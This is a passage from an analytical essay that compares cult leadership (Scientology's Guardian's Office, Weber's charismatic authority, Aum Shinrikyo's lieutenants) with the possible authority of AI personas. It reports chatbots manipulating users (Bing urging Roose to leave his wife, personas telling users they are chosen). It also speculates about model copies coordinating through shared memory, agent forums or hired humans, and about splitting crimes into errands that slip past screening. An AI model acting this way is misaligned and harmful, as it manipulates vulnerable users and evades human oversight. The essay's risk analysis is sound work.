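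Prosecutors offered to let Wolfe plead guilty to a minor offence if he explained what he had been doing and who had sent him. He seemed likely to accept, but in April 1977 he changed lawyers, and in May he pleaded guilty to a felony that carried up to five years in prison. A prosecutor told the judge that the government was "puzzled". The judge sentenced him to probation on 10 June. The same day, Wolfe repeated the false story to a grand jury and went to the Guardian's Office to report what the jurors had asked. He had risked prison to keep his superiors out of the case, but he was also protecting himself, since the truth would have exposed many more burglaries.

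After ten months in hiding, Meisner grew impatient and said he would act on his own. His colleagues put him under guard, and once handcuffed and gagged him to move him between buildings. He surrendered on 20 June 1977. On 8 July more than 200 FBI agents and other government staff searched two Scientology buildings in California for over 20 hours. Agents also searched the Washington office. The seized papers matched what Meisner had told prosecutors and revealed other plots, including one to frame the writer Paulette Cooper.

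### The convictions

A grand jury indicted eleven people in August 1978 in *United States v. Hubbard*. The court convicted nine of them in 1979 on facts that both sides had agreed. The other two, Kember and Budlong, fought extradition from Britain, arguing that the burglaries were political offences. The High Court in London rejected this argument, and a judge there found that they had ordered the burglaries in the interest of the church, and "in particular the interest of L. Ron Hubbard". An American jury convicted them in November 1980.

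| Person | Position | Convicted of | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Sue Hubbard | Controller | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Five years |
| Heldt | Head of the US Guardian's Office | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Four years |
| Snider | Heldt's deputy | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Four years |
| Weigand | Head of the US Information Bureau | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Four years |
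| Willardson | Weigand's deputy | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Four years |
| Raymond | Collections officer | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Five years |
| Wolfe | Agent at the IRS | Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Five years |
| Hermann | Supervisor of agents | Conspiracy to burgle offices and steal documents | Four years |
| Thomas | Agent at the Justice Department | Theft of government property | Six months, then probation |
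| Kember | Guardian | Aiding and abetting burglary | Two to six years |
| Budlong | Worldwide head of the Information Bureau | Aiding and abetting burglary | Two to six years |

### How large was the operation?

Popular accounts often describe up to 5,000 agents in 136 government agencies, embassies and private organisations. They usually cite a New York Times report of October 1993 about the church's tax exemption for the number of organisations, and a Time magazine article of January 1983 for the number of agents. Both news stories appeared years after the trials, and neither figure is a finding of the court in Washington.

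The figure of 5,000 agents is hard to believe. The D.C. Circuit cited an allegation that the Guardian's Office had "more than 1050 full-time staff", and Yingling gives a total of about 1,500 in 1981. Some agents may have been volunteers, so there could have been more agents than staff. But according to the church, the prosecutor testified that only a small percentage of the office's people knew about the crimes. The Washington operation that filled Willardson's cabinets depended on a few agents and their supervisors.

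The figure of 136 is more plausible because one agent could take papers from several offices, and the total includes private groups and other countries. It may also count places the office only planned to enter. The Washington case involved a handful of federal agencies.

### Hubbard's part and the church's account

The church says that the Guardian's Office acted on its own. In the account Yingling submitted, the office had become "an autonomous network" by the 1970s, with its own chain of command and locked premises, while the rest of the church's management was at sea or in Florida. Kember testified in Canada that she and Budlong had decided by themselves to break the law. The church says that its managers learned what the office had done only in June 1981, when they saw the seized documents attached to other people's lawsuits. The next month a group under David Miscavige, who later led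 the church, pressed Mary Sue Hubbard to resign. The church dismissed the people the courts had convicted and closed the office in 1983. By the church's account, L. Ron Hubbard was shocked when he learned in September 1981 what had happened.

Parts of this are credible. The Information Bureau did keep secrets from other staff, and even a critical history, *Scientology's Secret Service*, describes a strong rivalry between the Guardian's Office and the Sea Organization, the body that ran the ship. But the church was seeking tax exemption from the IRS when it gave this account, so it had a strong reason to blame a department that no longer existed. The timing is also strange, because the convictions had been public since 1979 and Hubbard's wife was among those convicted. The church explains that Guardian's Office executives had dismissed the case as religious persecution. Ordinary members might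 well have accepted that, but Hubbard had better sources of information.

He was also formally in charge. Under the agreed facts, he was "overall supervisor" of the Guardian's Office, Mary Sue Hubbard reported directly to him, and he could issue Guardian Orders himself. Prosecutors named him as an unindicted co-conspirator, meaning they believed he had taken part in the plot but did not charge him, so no court tested that belief in a trial. The orders to steal from the IRS and Interpol came from Kember, while the text Hubbard is known to have written called for legal action.

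There is better evidence that Hubbard still gave the office orders. In May 1977 Weigand described a plan to make a newspaper cartoonist's publishers drop him, which he said was "done off a recent LRH [Hubbard] order to myself". The plan involved letters of complaint, not burglary, but it means that Hubbard could instruct the man who ran the American spying directly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientologists' Loss of Tax-Exempt Status Upheld by U.S. Court*, the US Tax Court also found that Hubbard had kept "significant control" of the church after resigning as its head in 1966.

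Hubbard's followers worked hard to keep him out of the case. On 21 July 1976, three weeks after Wolfe's arrest, the Guardian's Office drew up Operation Bulldozer Leak, a plan to spread the rumour that Hubbard no longer controlled the church and was not legally liable for its actions. Undercover members, some posing as authors doing interviews, were to mention the rumour casually to officials, journalists and critics. The plan included sample lines for them to use. It does not prove that Hubbard was in control, since a true statement can also be spread by dishonest means. The "Red Box" order of 25 March 1977 is more damaging because its main purpose, according to the D.C. Circuit, was to hide or destroy proof that Hubbard and his wife had engaged in illegal activities. Staff would hardly have needed such an order unless they thought some of their papers incriminated him.

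A defector who had headed the Religious Technology Center, which controls Scientology's trademarks, later challenged the claim that Hubbard was a bystander in 1981. In a sworn statement that appears in *Declaration of Ford Greene* (Greene, 1995), the defector described reading dispatches in which Hubbard set out a plan for Scientology to separate itself from the acts of the Guardian's Office. If that is right, closing the office was partly Hubbard's idea, but it would not show that he knew of the burglaries while they were happening.

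In a lawsuit the church filed in 1978, a judge ordered Hubbard to testify about whether he was one of its managing agents. He did not appear, and the judge dismissed the case. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Starr, which is in *Scientology Court Files*.

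## What is charismatic authority, and can an AI persona hold it?

Rajneesh's followers married people they hardly knew and took shifts in a guard tower for a man most of them could not speak to. No law required this, and the movement was too young for custom to explain it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922) called the authority behind such obedience charismatic. He took the word "charisma" from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. His account in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* comes from *Economy and Society*, which was published after his death.

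### Three grounds for obedience

For Weber, a person has authority over a group if its members will probably obey that person's commands and regard them as legitimate. People obey, in his sense, when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. He therefore excludes influence that comes only from an advantage such as sexual attractiveness or skill in discussion. Someone who follows a friend's tax advice because the friend understands tax is not under the friend's authority.

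Habit, affection and self-interest can lead people to obey, but Weber considered them too unreliable to sustain a system of authority. Rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command, which he called legitimacy, and he distinguished three grounds for it. Legal authority rests on rules, and people obey an official only within the powers of the office. Sue Proffitt could stop voter registration in Wasco County because she was the county clerk, and any other clerk could have done the same. Traditional authority rests on long-standing custom and on loyalty to the person it puts in charge, such as a hereditary chief. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person's holiness, heroism or exemplary character, and to the order that this person reveals.

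Weber did not expect to find these types in pure form. Rajneesh's authority was mainly charismatic, but the ranch had department heads and weekly meetings. The Guardian's Office resembled a government department, although it served a founder whom Scientologists revered.

### What charisma requires

Charisma depends on how followers regard a leader, whatever the leader is really like. Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a possible example, while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a study of Weber and his critics, puts still more weight on the followers, arguing that charisma is a "collective representation", an idea that members of a group share, and that it owes more to their recognition than to the leader's magnetism.

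Followers give this recognition freely, usually in response to some sign, which was originally a miracle. But the leader claims to rule because of a mission, not because followers have consented, and people called to that mission have a duty to recognise it. A politician is supposed to accept that voters may choose someone else, whereas a charismatic leader, as Weber describes it, treats those who resist as having failed in their duty.

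The leader also creates new obligations, which may contradict scripture or custom, and followers accept them because the leader announced them. The leader has to keep proving that the gift is real. If the leader goes too long without success, and above all if followers stop benefiting, the authority is likely to disappear. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after a drought or a lost war and might have to abdicate.

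A charismatic leader's staff are disciples rather than officials, and the leader calls them personally. In the pure type of charismatic authority, they have no salary, rank or fixed duties and live on gifts or plunder. This arrangement rarely lasts. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization*, charismatic authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader because it depends on a personal relationship. A group that wants to continue needs an orderly way to decide who may command, and routinisation is the process by which charisma passes into offices and rules that provide one.

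Charismatic authority can pass from a founder to others in several ways. Followers can search for a successor who shows the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama. The founder can name an heir, the disciples can choose one, or the charisma can pass down a family. It can also attach to an office through a ritual, as when consecration makes a priest a bishop. Most disciples eventually want a secure living, which also pushes the group toward a settled organization. Scientology had moved far in that direction while Hubbard was still alive. Kember could issue a Guardian Order because she held the office of Guardian, whether or not her staff found her extraordinary.

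### Experiments on charisma

Sociologists describe what charisma does once followers have recognised it. Psychologists have tried to find out what creates the impression of charisma, and technique seems to be part of the answer. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011) trained people in "charismatic leadership tactics", such as metaphors and expressive gestures. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers to training or a control group. Co-workers rated the managers at the start and again three months later, with more than 300 raters each time. In the second experiment, 41 business students gave a speech, took the training and gave the speech again six weeks later. Recordings of the speeches were rated by 135 independent assessors.

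The training raised charisma ratings by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on average, usually considered a medium-sized effect. In its summary, the British Psychological Society reports that speeches with more of the tactics also scored higher on trust, competence and influence, but warns that inexperienced speakers who overdo them can end up parodying themselves. The first experiment was small, and the second had no group that repeated the speech without training, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one later attempt, by Klüser and colleagues in 2026, with mixed results. Training again increased the use of the tactics, which generally improved followers' evaluations, but not on every measure.

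People can rate someone highly without obeying them. *Experiments on Charisma*, by Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, describes a study that measured work rather than ratings. The researchers hired people to sort mail and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Workers who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17 per cent more than workers who heard a standard one, an effect comparable to that of strong financial incentives. This is good evidence that style alone can change behaviour, although the workers only did more of a job they had already agreed to do.

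Followers' prior beliefs about a speaker also matter. In *The Power of Charisma*, Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues (2011) played recorded prayers to about twenty devout Christians and about twenty secular people in a brain scanner. They told participants that some speakers were not Christians, some were ordinary Christians and some were Christians with healing powers. In fact, all the speakers were ordinary Christians. When the Christian participants heard a supposed healer, activity fell in frontal brain regions that help control attention and judgement. Those whose activity fell more later rated the speaker as more charismatic and reported a stronger sense of God's presence.

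The researchers suggested that people relax their critical judgement for a speaker they already trust. The finding fits that idea but does not prove it, because these regions take part in many mental tasks. The groups were also small, and nobody asked the participants to do anything for the healer.

A language model can produce any number of metaphors and rhetorical questions, so it can use the verbal tactics Antonakis describes. It can't use the gestures unless it has an avatar. It may also benefit from something like the healer's label, since many users start a conversation believing that the system knows almost everything.

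### The case for a charismatic AI

Morgan Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements at Michigan State University, makes the most direct argument that AI can be charismatic. A summary of Shipley's *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* says that AI can work as a charismatic figure without appearing on a stage, founding a church or gathering disciples. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, the same essay under another title, Shipley (2026) concedes that AI has no creed or congregation and no charisma in the ordinary human sense. The argument is about the relationship between chatbot and user. A chatbot answers almost at once, adapts to the user's circumstances and recalls earlier requests. It can tell people what their suffering means and sound authoritative, even though the question has no objectively correct answer.

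Each exchange with an AI makes its replies more personal, and over time a user may come to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide. Some scholars call this "generative charisma". A religious leader's followers usually recognise the leader's charisma together, whereas an AI gains authority with one person at a time.

Shipley's evidence is weaker than the argument. The essay cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. But people can take comfort from a chatbot without believing that it has extraordinary gifts. One of Shipley's examples, GitaGPT, gives guidance from the Bhagavad Gita through avatars of the Hindu god Krishna, so much of its authority comes from a much older tradition. Another example, the mindfulness teacher Vy Le, uses AI to help people find an inner guru,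 which places the wisdom in the user.

The philosopher Neil McArthur (2023), in *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, predicted that people would worship chatbots. He listed traits that AI shares with a god or prophet: apparently limitless knowledge, great creativity, freedom from hunger and pain, a willingness to guide anyone who asks, and immortality. Believers would need no priests to reach it, so "everyone will be a prophet", and they would argue online about which AI was truly divine. McArthur calculated that if a billion people used chatbots and 0.05 per cent worshipped one, the believers would equal Scientology's roughly half a million. He assumed that percentage to show how small a share of users would be needed to match Scientology.

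*From chatbots to astral intelligences*, a paper on religious experience, offers some evidence of how such beliefs begin. It identifies three things that encourage people to see chatbots as spiritually alive, which are replies that seem like mind-reading, one-sided emotional bonds, and glitches. It also discusses people who meet AI characters in dreams, much as Amy, the would-be hijacker in Barker's account, believed she met her guru. In both cases, much of the leader's presence came from the follower's own mind.

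Formal worship of AI has so far needed human organisers. Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, created a church called Way of the Future and registered it with the IRS. Its members were to revere an AI.

### How does a persona measure up?

Some users attribute extraordinary gifts to a persona. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, says in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025) that people tend to see agency in inanimate things and readily mistake a chatbot's fluency for wisdom. Some think it offers "secret wisdom". Weber's definition requires only that followers believe in the gift, so it doesn't matter whether an AI really has one, or has any inner life. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda,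 quoted in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026), says that AI may help with information and training but cannot transmit spirituality. He may be right about spirituality, but a persona can still have charisma if its followers believe otherwise.

It is harder to establish what these users are recognising. They may simply think the system is well informed, which is influence rather than authority. Or they may admire the company and its leaders. Inken Prohl (2026) argues in *AI and Religion* that AI has become a religion because of how people talk about it, not because they worship machines, as when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of a "magical intelligence in the sky". The University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion?* rejects that idea but jokes about "Pope Altman". If users are in awe of the company, the persona is more like its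 spokesman than a prophet. An experiment like Schjoedt's could separate these explanations by giving users identical replies under the names of their own companion, a famous company and an unknown program, and then asking them to make a sacrifice.

Users of AI companions are largely under no duty to recognise them as leaders, and a user who closes the app betrays no one. Singler describes chatbots as "overly friendly, and nigh on sycophantic" and attributes this to the commercial need to keep people using them. A companion designed to please depends on its users' approval, whereas Weber wrote that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on his followers' approval. The exceptions are personas that tell users they have been chosen, as the spiral personas of 2025 did.

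The same flattery makes it hard for a persona to impose new obligations. Harris Wiseman, who writes on religion and science, warns of a "generative echo chamber" that tells people what they want to hear and never unsettles them, whereas a prophet tells them what they don't want to hear. In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), Webb Keane and Ambuj Tewari liken chatbots to oracles. People bring an oracle their own question and leave with an answer, but a charismatic leader can send them on a mission they never asked about.

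Chatbots sometimes make demands. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted him to leave his wife. Roose wrote about the exchange in The New York Times, and McArthur quotes it at length. Roose refused, but that is little evidence of how a user who has spent a year with a companion would respond. Flattery could also create obligations indirectly. If a user wonders aloud whether they have a mission, an agreeable persona may confirm it and add details, and the user may then feel bound by what seems to be a message from outside.

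A persona has no life story in which it proved itself by suffering, performing miracles or leading people to safety, but it can seem to prove itself every day by solving a problem or remembering a painful detail. Personas also fail in public. According to TechRadar, a Catholic "priest" chatbot told users that they could baptise babies in Gatorade. *From chatbots to astral intelligences* reports that glitches encourage belief, which suggests that some users will take a malfunction as a sign rather than as evidence against a persona's divine wisdom. If so, a persona's authority could survive failures that would ruin a guru, at least among people who are already convinced.

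Shipley is right that a persona does not need a church, since Weber says that the head of a household can exercise authority without a staff. But Weber also describes charismatic communities as sharing an emotional bond, and if charisma is an idea that a group holds in common, one person's private devotion to a chatbot does not qualify. Users may still form groups. McArthur expects believers to gather online, where people would gain standing by interpreting what their AIs had told them. Religious habits could help, since *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) predicts that more religious people will be more open to advice from AI, partly because of what religion teaches and the habits of mind it fosters.

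### Is a model update a succession crisis?

When a company changes or retires a model, attached users can suddenly lose the character they knew. In February 2023, the makers of the companion app Replika gave no warning before removing its ability to talk explicitly about sex. McArthur reports that users who believed they were in an intimate relationship were so distraught that forum moderators posted suicide prevention hotlines. Users also protested when OpenAI later withdrew its GPT-4o model.

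These reactions resemble followers' reactions to the death of a guru in that people had bonded with a particular character, so a more capable replacement does not console them. McArthur thinks a sudden change to an AI that people worshipped might even turn them violently against its designers.

In other ways, an update differs from a succession crisis. A succession crisis is a struggle over who may now command the group, and it involves disciples whose status and income depend on the outcome. Replika's users had no group to inherit or offices to fill. They wanted the old companion back, which makes their distress closer to bereavement or a broken engagement. The company also kept control throughout and could restore the old behaviour, whereas a church cannot bring back a dead founder. The company's right to decide came from ownership and contracts, which is legal authority.

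An update would look more like a succession if users argued over which new model was the true heir and then obeyed the one they accepted. In other respects, an ordinary AI companion compares with Weber's account as follows.

| Condition | Ordinary AI companion | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Followers see extraordinary gifts | Met for some users | Whether the same replies carry less weight under another name |
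| Recognition is a duty | Fails | Users who feel disloyal when they doubt or leave |
| The leader creates new obligations | Mostly fails | Users who meet costly demands they did not suggest |
| Success keeps proving the gift | Untested over long periods | Whether devotion survives serious and repeated errors |
| Followers share the belief | Untested | Users who accept a persona because others do |
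| Authority passes to a successor | Untested | Users who transfer their obedience to a new model |

A persona could still influence what people do without having authority over them. A user who buys land because a chatbot has convinced them that it is a good investment is acting on persuasion, not obedience. Authority makes a difference when the next request is dangerous or plainly wrong, because followers who accept a leader's authority can act without being convinced, while an adviser who relies on persuasion has to convince them each time and may fail.

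## How do lieutenants turn a leader's wishes into operations?

Followers who accept a leader's authority may be willing to do dangerous things, but they still need to know where to go and what to bring. A lieutenant is a trusted follower who works out these details. Sheela turned her evening talks with Rajneesh into orders for department heads, and the Guardian's Office turned a wish to clear government files into numbered targets.

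An inner circle of lieutenants decides what the leader's vague remark requires, then plans the work and chooses people for it. It hides the plan from other members and rewards or punishes those who know. Using lieutenants also makes the leader's involvement easier to deny, because a follower who took orders from a lieutenant can testify only about the lieutenant. But a leader who never quite gives an order has less control over what lieutenants do in his name, as the stabbing of Rajneesh's own doctor suggests.

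### Obeying before the order comes

Subordinates sometimes act on what they think a leader wants without waiting to be told. In *Working Towards the Führer*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) used this anticipatory obedience to explain why Nazi rule grew steadily more violent even though Hitler paid little attention to daily government. Hitler disliked reading documents and gave only occasional, cryptic instructions, usually by word of mouth. In October 1938 the head of his chancellery had to beg for a meeting, having last reported to him in detail almost seven weeks earlier.

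Nazi officials guessed what Hitler wanted. In a routine speech in 1934, Werner Willikens of the food ministry said that everyone had a duty "to try to work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who guessed wrong would soon notice, but that the work of those who guessed right would one day suddenly become law.

Kershaw gives Hitler three functions in this arrangement. As unifier, he stood for a vision vague enough for rival factions to share. As activator, he inspired people to start their own projects. As enabler, he lent his authority to almost anything that served his known aims. In occupied Poland, Hitler asked only that his regional chiefs be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed in brutality to reach that goal first. In 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000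 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others thought Hitler should decide, but Greiser replied that he didn't need to ask Hitler again, since Hitler had already let him use his own judgement in the treatment of the Jews.

The leader still plays an active part. Hitler set the tone in his speeches, expressly approved the pogrom of November 1938 that Goebbels had instigated, and used his private notepaper to authorise the killing of disabled people. Some people helped him without believing in him, and Kershaw counts among them careerists and shopkeepers who wanted to ruin a competitor. To act on a leader's wishes without waiting for orders, followers need a rough idea of the leader's goal, a likely reward and some rivalry with one another. A small religious group can have all three.

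### Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted yoga teacher, founded the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo in 1984. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* estimates that it had at most 10,000 members in Japan. By 1995, about 1,100 of them had renounced the world to live in its communes. On 20 March that year, members released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*.

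In June 1994 Aum declared its own government, with 22 ministries, each run by a senior follower. Yoshihiro Inoue, who had joined at 16, ran the "intelligence ministry". A vice-minister of the "home affairs ministry" drove one of the subway attackers, according to an appeal judgment published by Courts of Japan. Senior figures such as Hideo Murai, the head of Aum's scientific work, passed on Asahara's orders. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that the hierarchy hid each unit's work from the others, so even many senior members seem not to have known how large the weapons programme was. Rivalry also made lieutenants readier to commit atrocities, and some tried to win favour by suggesting people to kill.

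Asahara was much more involved in details than Hitler was. The Tokyo District Court's 2004 judgment on him, also published by Courts of Japan, describes how in November 1989 he ordered six followers to kill Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families. These lieutenants solved the practical problems themselves, but they asked Asahara before widening the crime. One of them got Sakamoto's address by telephoning another lawyer, a lay member of Aum. When Sakamoto did not appear at his railway station, they phoned Asahara, who told them to enter the flat and kill the family too.

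The abduction of Kiyoshi Kariya in February 1995 followed a similar pattern. His sister had gone into hiding because she feared that Aum would take all her property, and two lieutenants suggested seizing Kariya to find out where she was. Asahara answered that they might have to "poa" Kariya, Aum's word for killing someone and supposedly sending them to a better rebirth. After Murai whispered to him, Asahara noticed that members who had never taken part in a crime were listening. He withdrew the word, muttered something vaguer and went into the next room, where he gave detailed orders to a chosen few.

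Kariya's kidnappers could improvise in carrying out Asahara's order but could not call it off. Asahara's plan relied on a laser device to dazzle Kariya's bodyguard. When the device failed in a test on passers-by, the kidnappers devised another plan on the spot. During the abduction they heard that Kariya's sister had telephoned to say she would not join. They kept Kariya anyway, partly because they did not feel able to release him without a new order from Asahara, and he died under the anaesthetic they gave him.

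Asahara also used crimes to bind people to him. He ordered, through Murai, that one of the kidnappers strangle Kariya, so that the kidnapper would be available for later crimes. Kariya was already dead by then, but the others didn't tell the kidnapper and let him go ahead. Asahara had earlier promoted a follower for attacking an 82-year-old man who had helped a family leave Aum, and learned only afterwards that the attack had not harmed the man.

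### Who ordered the subway attack?

After a dinner on 18 March 1995, when a police raid seemed near, Asahara told five senior followers to ride home with him in his limousine. He asked them how Aum should respond to the raid. The 2004 judgment sets out what each of them proposed.

| Proposal | Who made it | Asahara's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a disaster comparable to the recent Kobe earthquake, which he believed had delayed an earlier raid | Murai | Agreed |
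| Release sarin on the subway | Murai, after a remark by Inoue | Agreed and put Murai in command |
| Use four named men as attackers | Murai | Agreed and added a fifth |
| Bomb the home of a scholar friendly to Aum, so that Aum would look like a victim | Aum's lawyer | Agreed |
| Bomb Aum's own Tokyo headquarters for the same reason | Inoue | Agreed, but chose a firebomb |

Asahara also asked Seiichi Endo, a biologist, whether he could make the gas, and Endo said he could if conditions allowed. The court found that a lieutenant had the idea, while Asahara posed the problem, approved the answer and assigned the people. His approval mattered because Aum's rules forbade killing. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, a Japanese court reporter's account, says only the guru could authorise an exception.

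Asahara blamed his disciples, and his lawyers argued that he was no longer in command when the attack took place, according to CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*. Murai, who was stabbed to death in April 1995, could not contradict this argument. His death also made it harder to establish who had ordered an earlier gas attack in Matsumoto, which killed seven people. Endo testified that Asahara had ordered it, while two other senior members said Murai had (The Japan Times, 1999). Yasuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, took his instructions from senior members. He said he could not refuse orders he believed came from Asahara (The Japan Times, 1997).

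Judges also disagreed about Inoue. *Naivete, limited role save Inoue from death sentence* (Miyauchi, 2000) reports that the court that first tried him, in June 2000, found he had given only logistical support and coordination. It held that Asahara gave him no order in the limousine to supervise the attack, whereas the 2004 judgment held that Asahara did. The disagreement affects how much blame Inoue deserves but has little bearing on Asahara's guilt, because both courts placed Asahara among the planners. The 2004 court convicted Asahara of ordering the attack and held him responsible for twelve other crimes, listed in WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. Japan executed Asahara and twelve senior followers in July 2018.

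### Why did educated members comply?

One of the five subway attackers was a physician and the other four had scientific training. They knew what the gas would do, and four of them had never killed before. According to *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, Aum attracted such people by offering them a part in saving the world. One attacker, who had a postgraduate degree in physics, turned down a job at a leading company after Asahara asked who would save the world if young people like him did not.

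Education did little to protect Aum's members once they had joined. The group taught that Asahara was always right and that doubt showed a lack of spiritual progress, so a member who saw a flaw in an order had reason to keep quiet. Long yoga sessions, and later LSD, produced intense experiences that members credited to Asahara. They slept very little, heard no outside news and feared going to hell if they left.

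Aum's doctrine also made murder seem like an honour. As early as 1987, Asahara preached that a disciple who killed on a guru's orders could gain merit. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill Sakamoto, because he took it as recognition of his spiritual rank. Earlier crimes added to the pressure to obey. In 1988 Aum's leaders covered up a member's accidental death, and a few months later followers killed a man who knew about it and wanted to leave. Inoue's lawyers argued that refusing to take part in the subway attack would have put his own life at risk.

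Miyauchi reports that Inoue's judges thought Asahara had "limited his thoughts and deeds significantly" but had not removed his will, and that Inoue knew his acts were illegal. This is close to Lalich's idea of bounded choice. The judges took Asahara's influence into account in sentencing, although Japanese courts generally refused to treat mind control as grounds for leniency.

### What could replace lieutenants for an AI?

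A capable model can do much of a lieutenant's planning. It can divide a goal into steps, draft messages and revise the plan when something fails, as Aum's kidnappers did when their laser was useless. A user attached to an AI persona might also act on wishes it has only hinted at. But one user cannot attack five trains on the same morning, as Aum's members did, and if the police arrest that user, nobody else is there to continue the plan.

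A popular model's conversations with millions of people are separate, though their number can make the model look like a leader with millions of followers. Each copy of the model normally has access only to its own conversation and whatever the company has stored about that user. But the copies have similar tendencies because their training is identical. A model that tends to tell users they have a mission may do so in thousands of conversations at once, much as Nazi officials pushed in the same direction without direct orders. Those officials could see which of their rivals Hitler rewarded, however, while an isolated copy has no information about how the others are doing.

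Copies might still coordinate a little by predicting what the others would choose, as two people who lose each other in a city may both go to the main station. They could settle on a date or a place this way, but one copy could not learn that another copy's user had backed out, so a joint operation would need some channel between conversations.

Operator instructions are the simplest channel. The company that runs a companion can place hidden text ahead of every conversation, and a single edit could make every user's persona ask for the same thing. This comes closest to a Guardian Order, but the planner would then be the company, or an intruder with access to its systems. A shared memory file that many copies could read and write would allow more coordination. One copy could record that its user had found a job in a government office, and another could assign the next task. Companies usually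 store a companion's memories separately for each user, so someone would have to build such a file, or the copies would need a website where they could all post.

### What does Moltbook show?

Such a website, Moltbook, opened in January 2026. It is a forum modelled on Reddit for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and use software tools. More than 1.5 million agents had signed up by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). One of them, RenBot, announced a religion called Crustafarianism, which uses a lobster shedding its shell as a metaphor for an agent discarding old information. The religion's website claims 1,061 adherents, according to *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026).

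Moltbook shows that agents with many different owners can exchange text on a huge scale and take up one another's themes, but it is much less clear who decides what they post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the forum as having no human users in the loop, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges disputes about human presence and about whether accounts are really agents. Hyde notes that MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theatre". *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report subtitled "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". An owner can tell an agent what to write, so a manifesto on Moltbook is weak evidence that the agent has aims of its own.

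*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts on the forum received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. A few posts could therefore reach a very large audience, which would help anyone trying to coordinate agents. But upvotes are weak evidence of an organisation, because giving one takes an agent no effort. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found many of the statistical patterns of human online communities, though those patterns also appear among people who share no plan. Better evidence would be agents that took different parts of one job, reported back and changed course together. A comparison with Aum would also depend on what the agents then asked their owners to do.

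### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can also pay strangers to act as its human proxies. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace for this where tasks included attending a meeting and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti.

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had arrived through software connections rather than the website. People can use these connections too, so the tasks did not necessarily originate with AI agents, and the clearest abuse came from human operators. One of the strongest candidates for an agent acting independently was an account called "Clawdia" that requested an urgent delivery, but the researchers could not rule out a person behind it.

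The marketplace can provide some of the secrecy and deniability that Aum got from its hierarchy. It labelled the poster as human in 300 of 303 tasks, including all 99 posted through software, so workers could not reliably tell who was employing them. They also saw only their own task, not its purpose. The median price was $25 per worker, and the tasks drew 50,953 applications. Much less work seems to have been done, at least in the first weeks, and 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no record of a worker filling them.

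Hired strangers are also less dependable than disciples. A worker who becomes suspicious can go to the police without losing a guru or a community. The tasks therefore have to look harmless, but many of the 303 did not. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of them with one false alarm. A careful planner could evade such rules by splitting a crime into innocent-looking errands, but would still need money and an account to pay from. A user attached to the persona could provide both, acting as its lieutenant while strangers did the work that Aum gave to believers.

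## Can a leader direct people without being present?

An AI persona can't meet anyone, so leaders whom most followers never met make a closer comparison than Rajneesh or Asahara. Rajneesh lived among his followers even during his years of public silence, and Asahara discussed the subway attack with his lieutenants in his own car. David Berg, by contrast, ran the Children of God by letter for more than twenty years, and L. Ron Hubbard spent his last years hiding even from the managers of his church. Whoever wrote the posts behind QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, never gave a name or showed a face.

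### David Berg's letters

Berg, a former minister, founded the Children of God in California in 1968 to convert hippies. Members gave up outside jobs, lived in communes and preached that the world was about to end. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, the group had about 200 members in February 1970. In April 1971 Berg moved to London and began directing the group's leaders in America by post. He called himself Moses David, so followers called his writings "Mo Letters". Shepherd and Shepherd, in *The Moral Career of a New Religious Movement*, count more than 3,000 of them by his death in 1994. By then only a handful of followers had seen or spoken to him, but all felt they knew him well from the letters' casual, uninhibited style.

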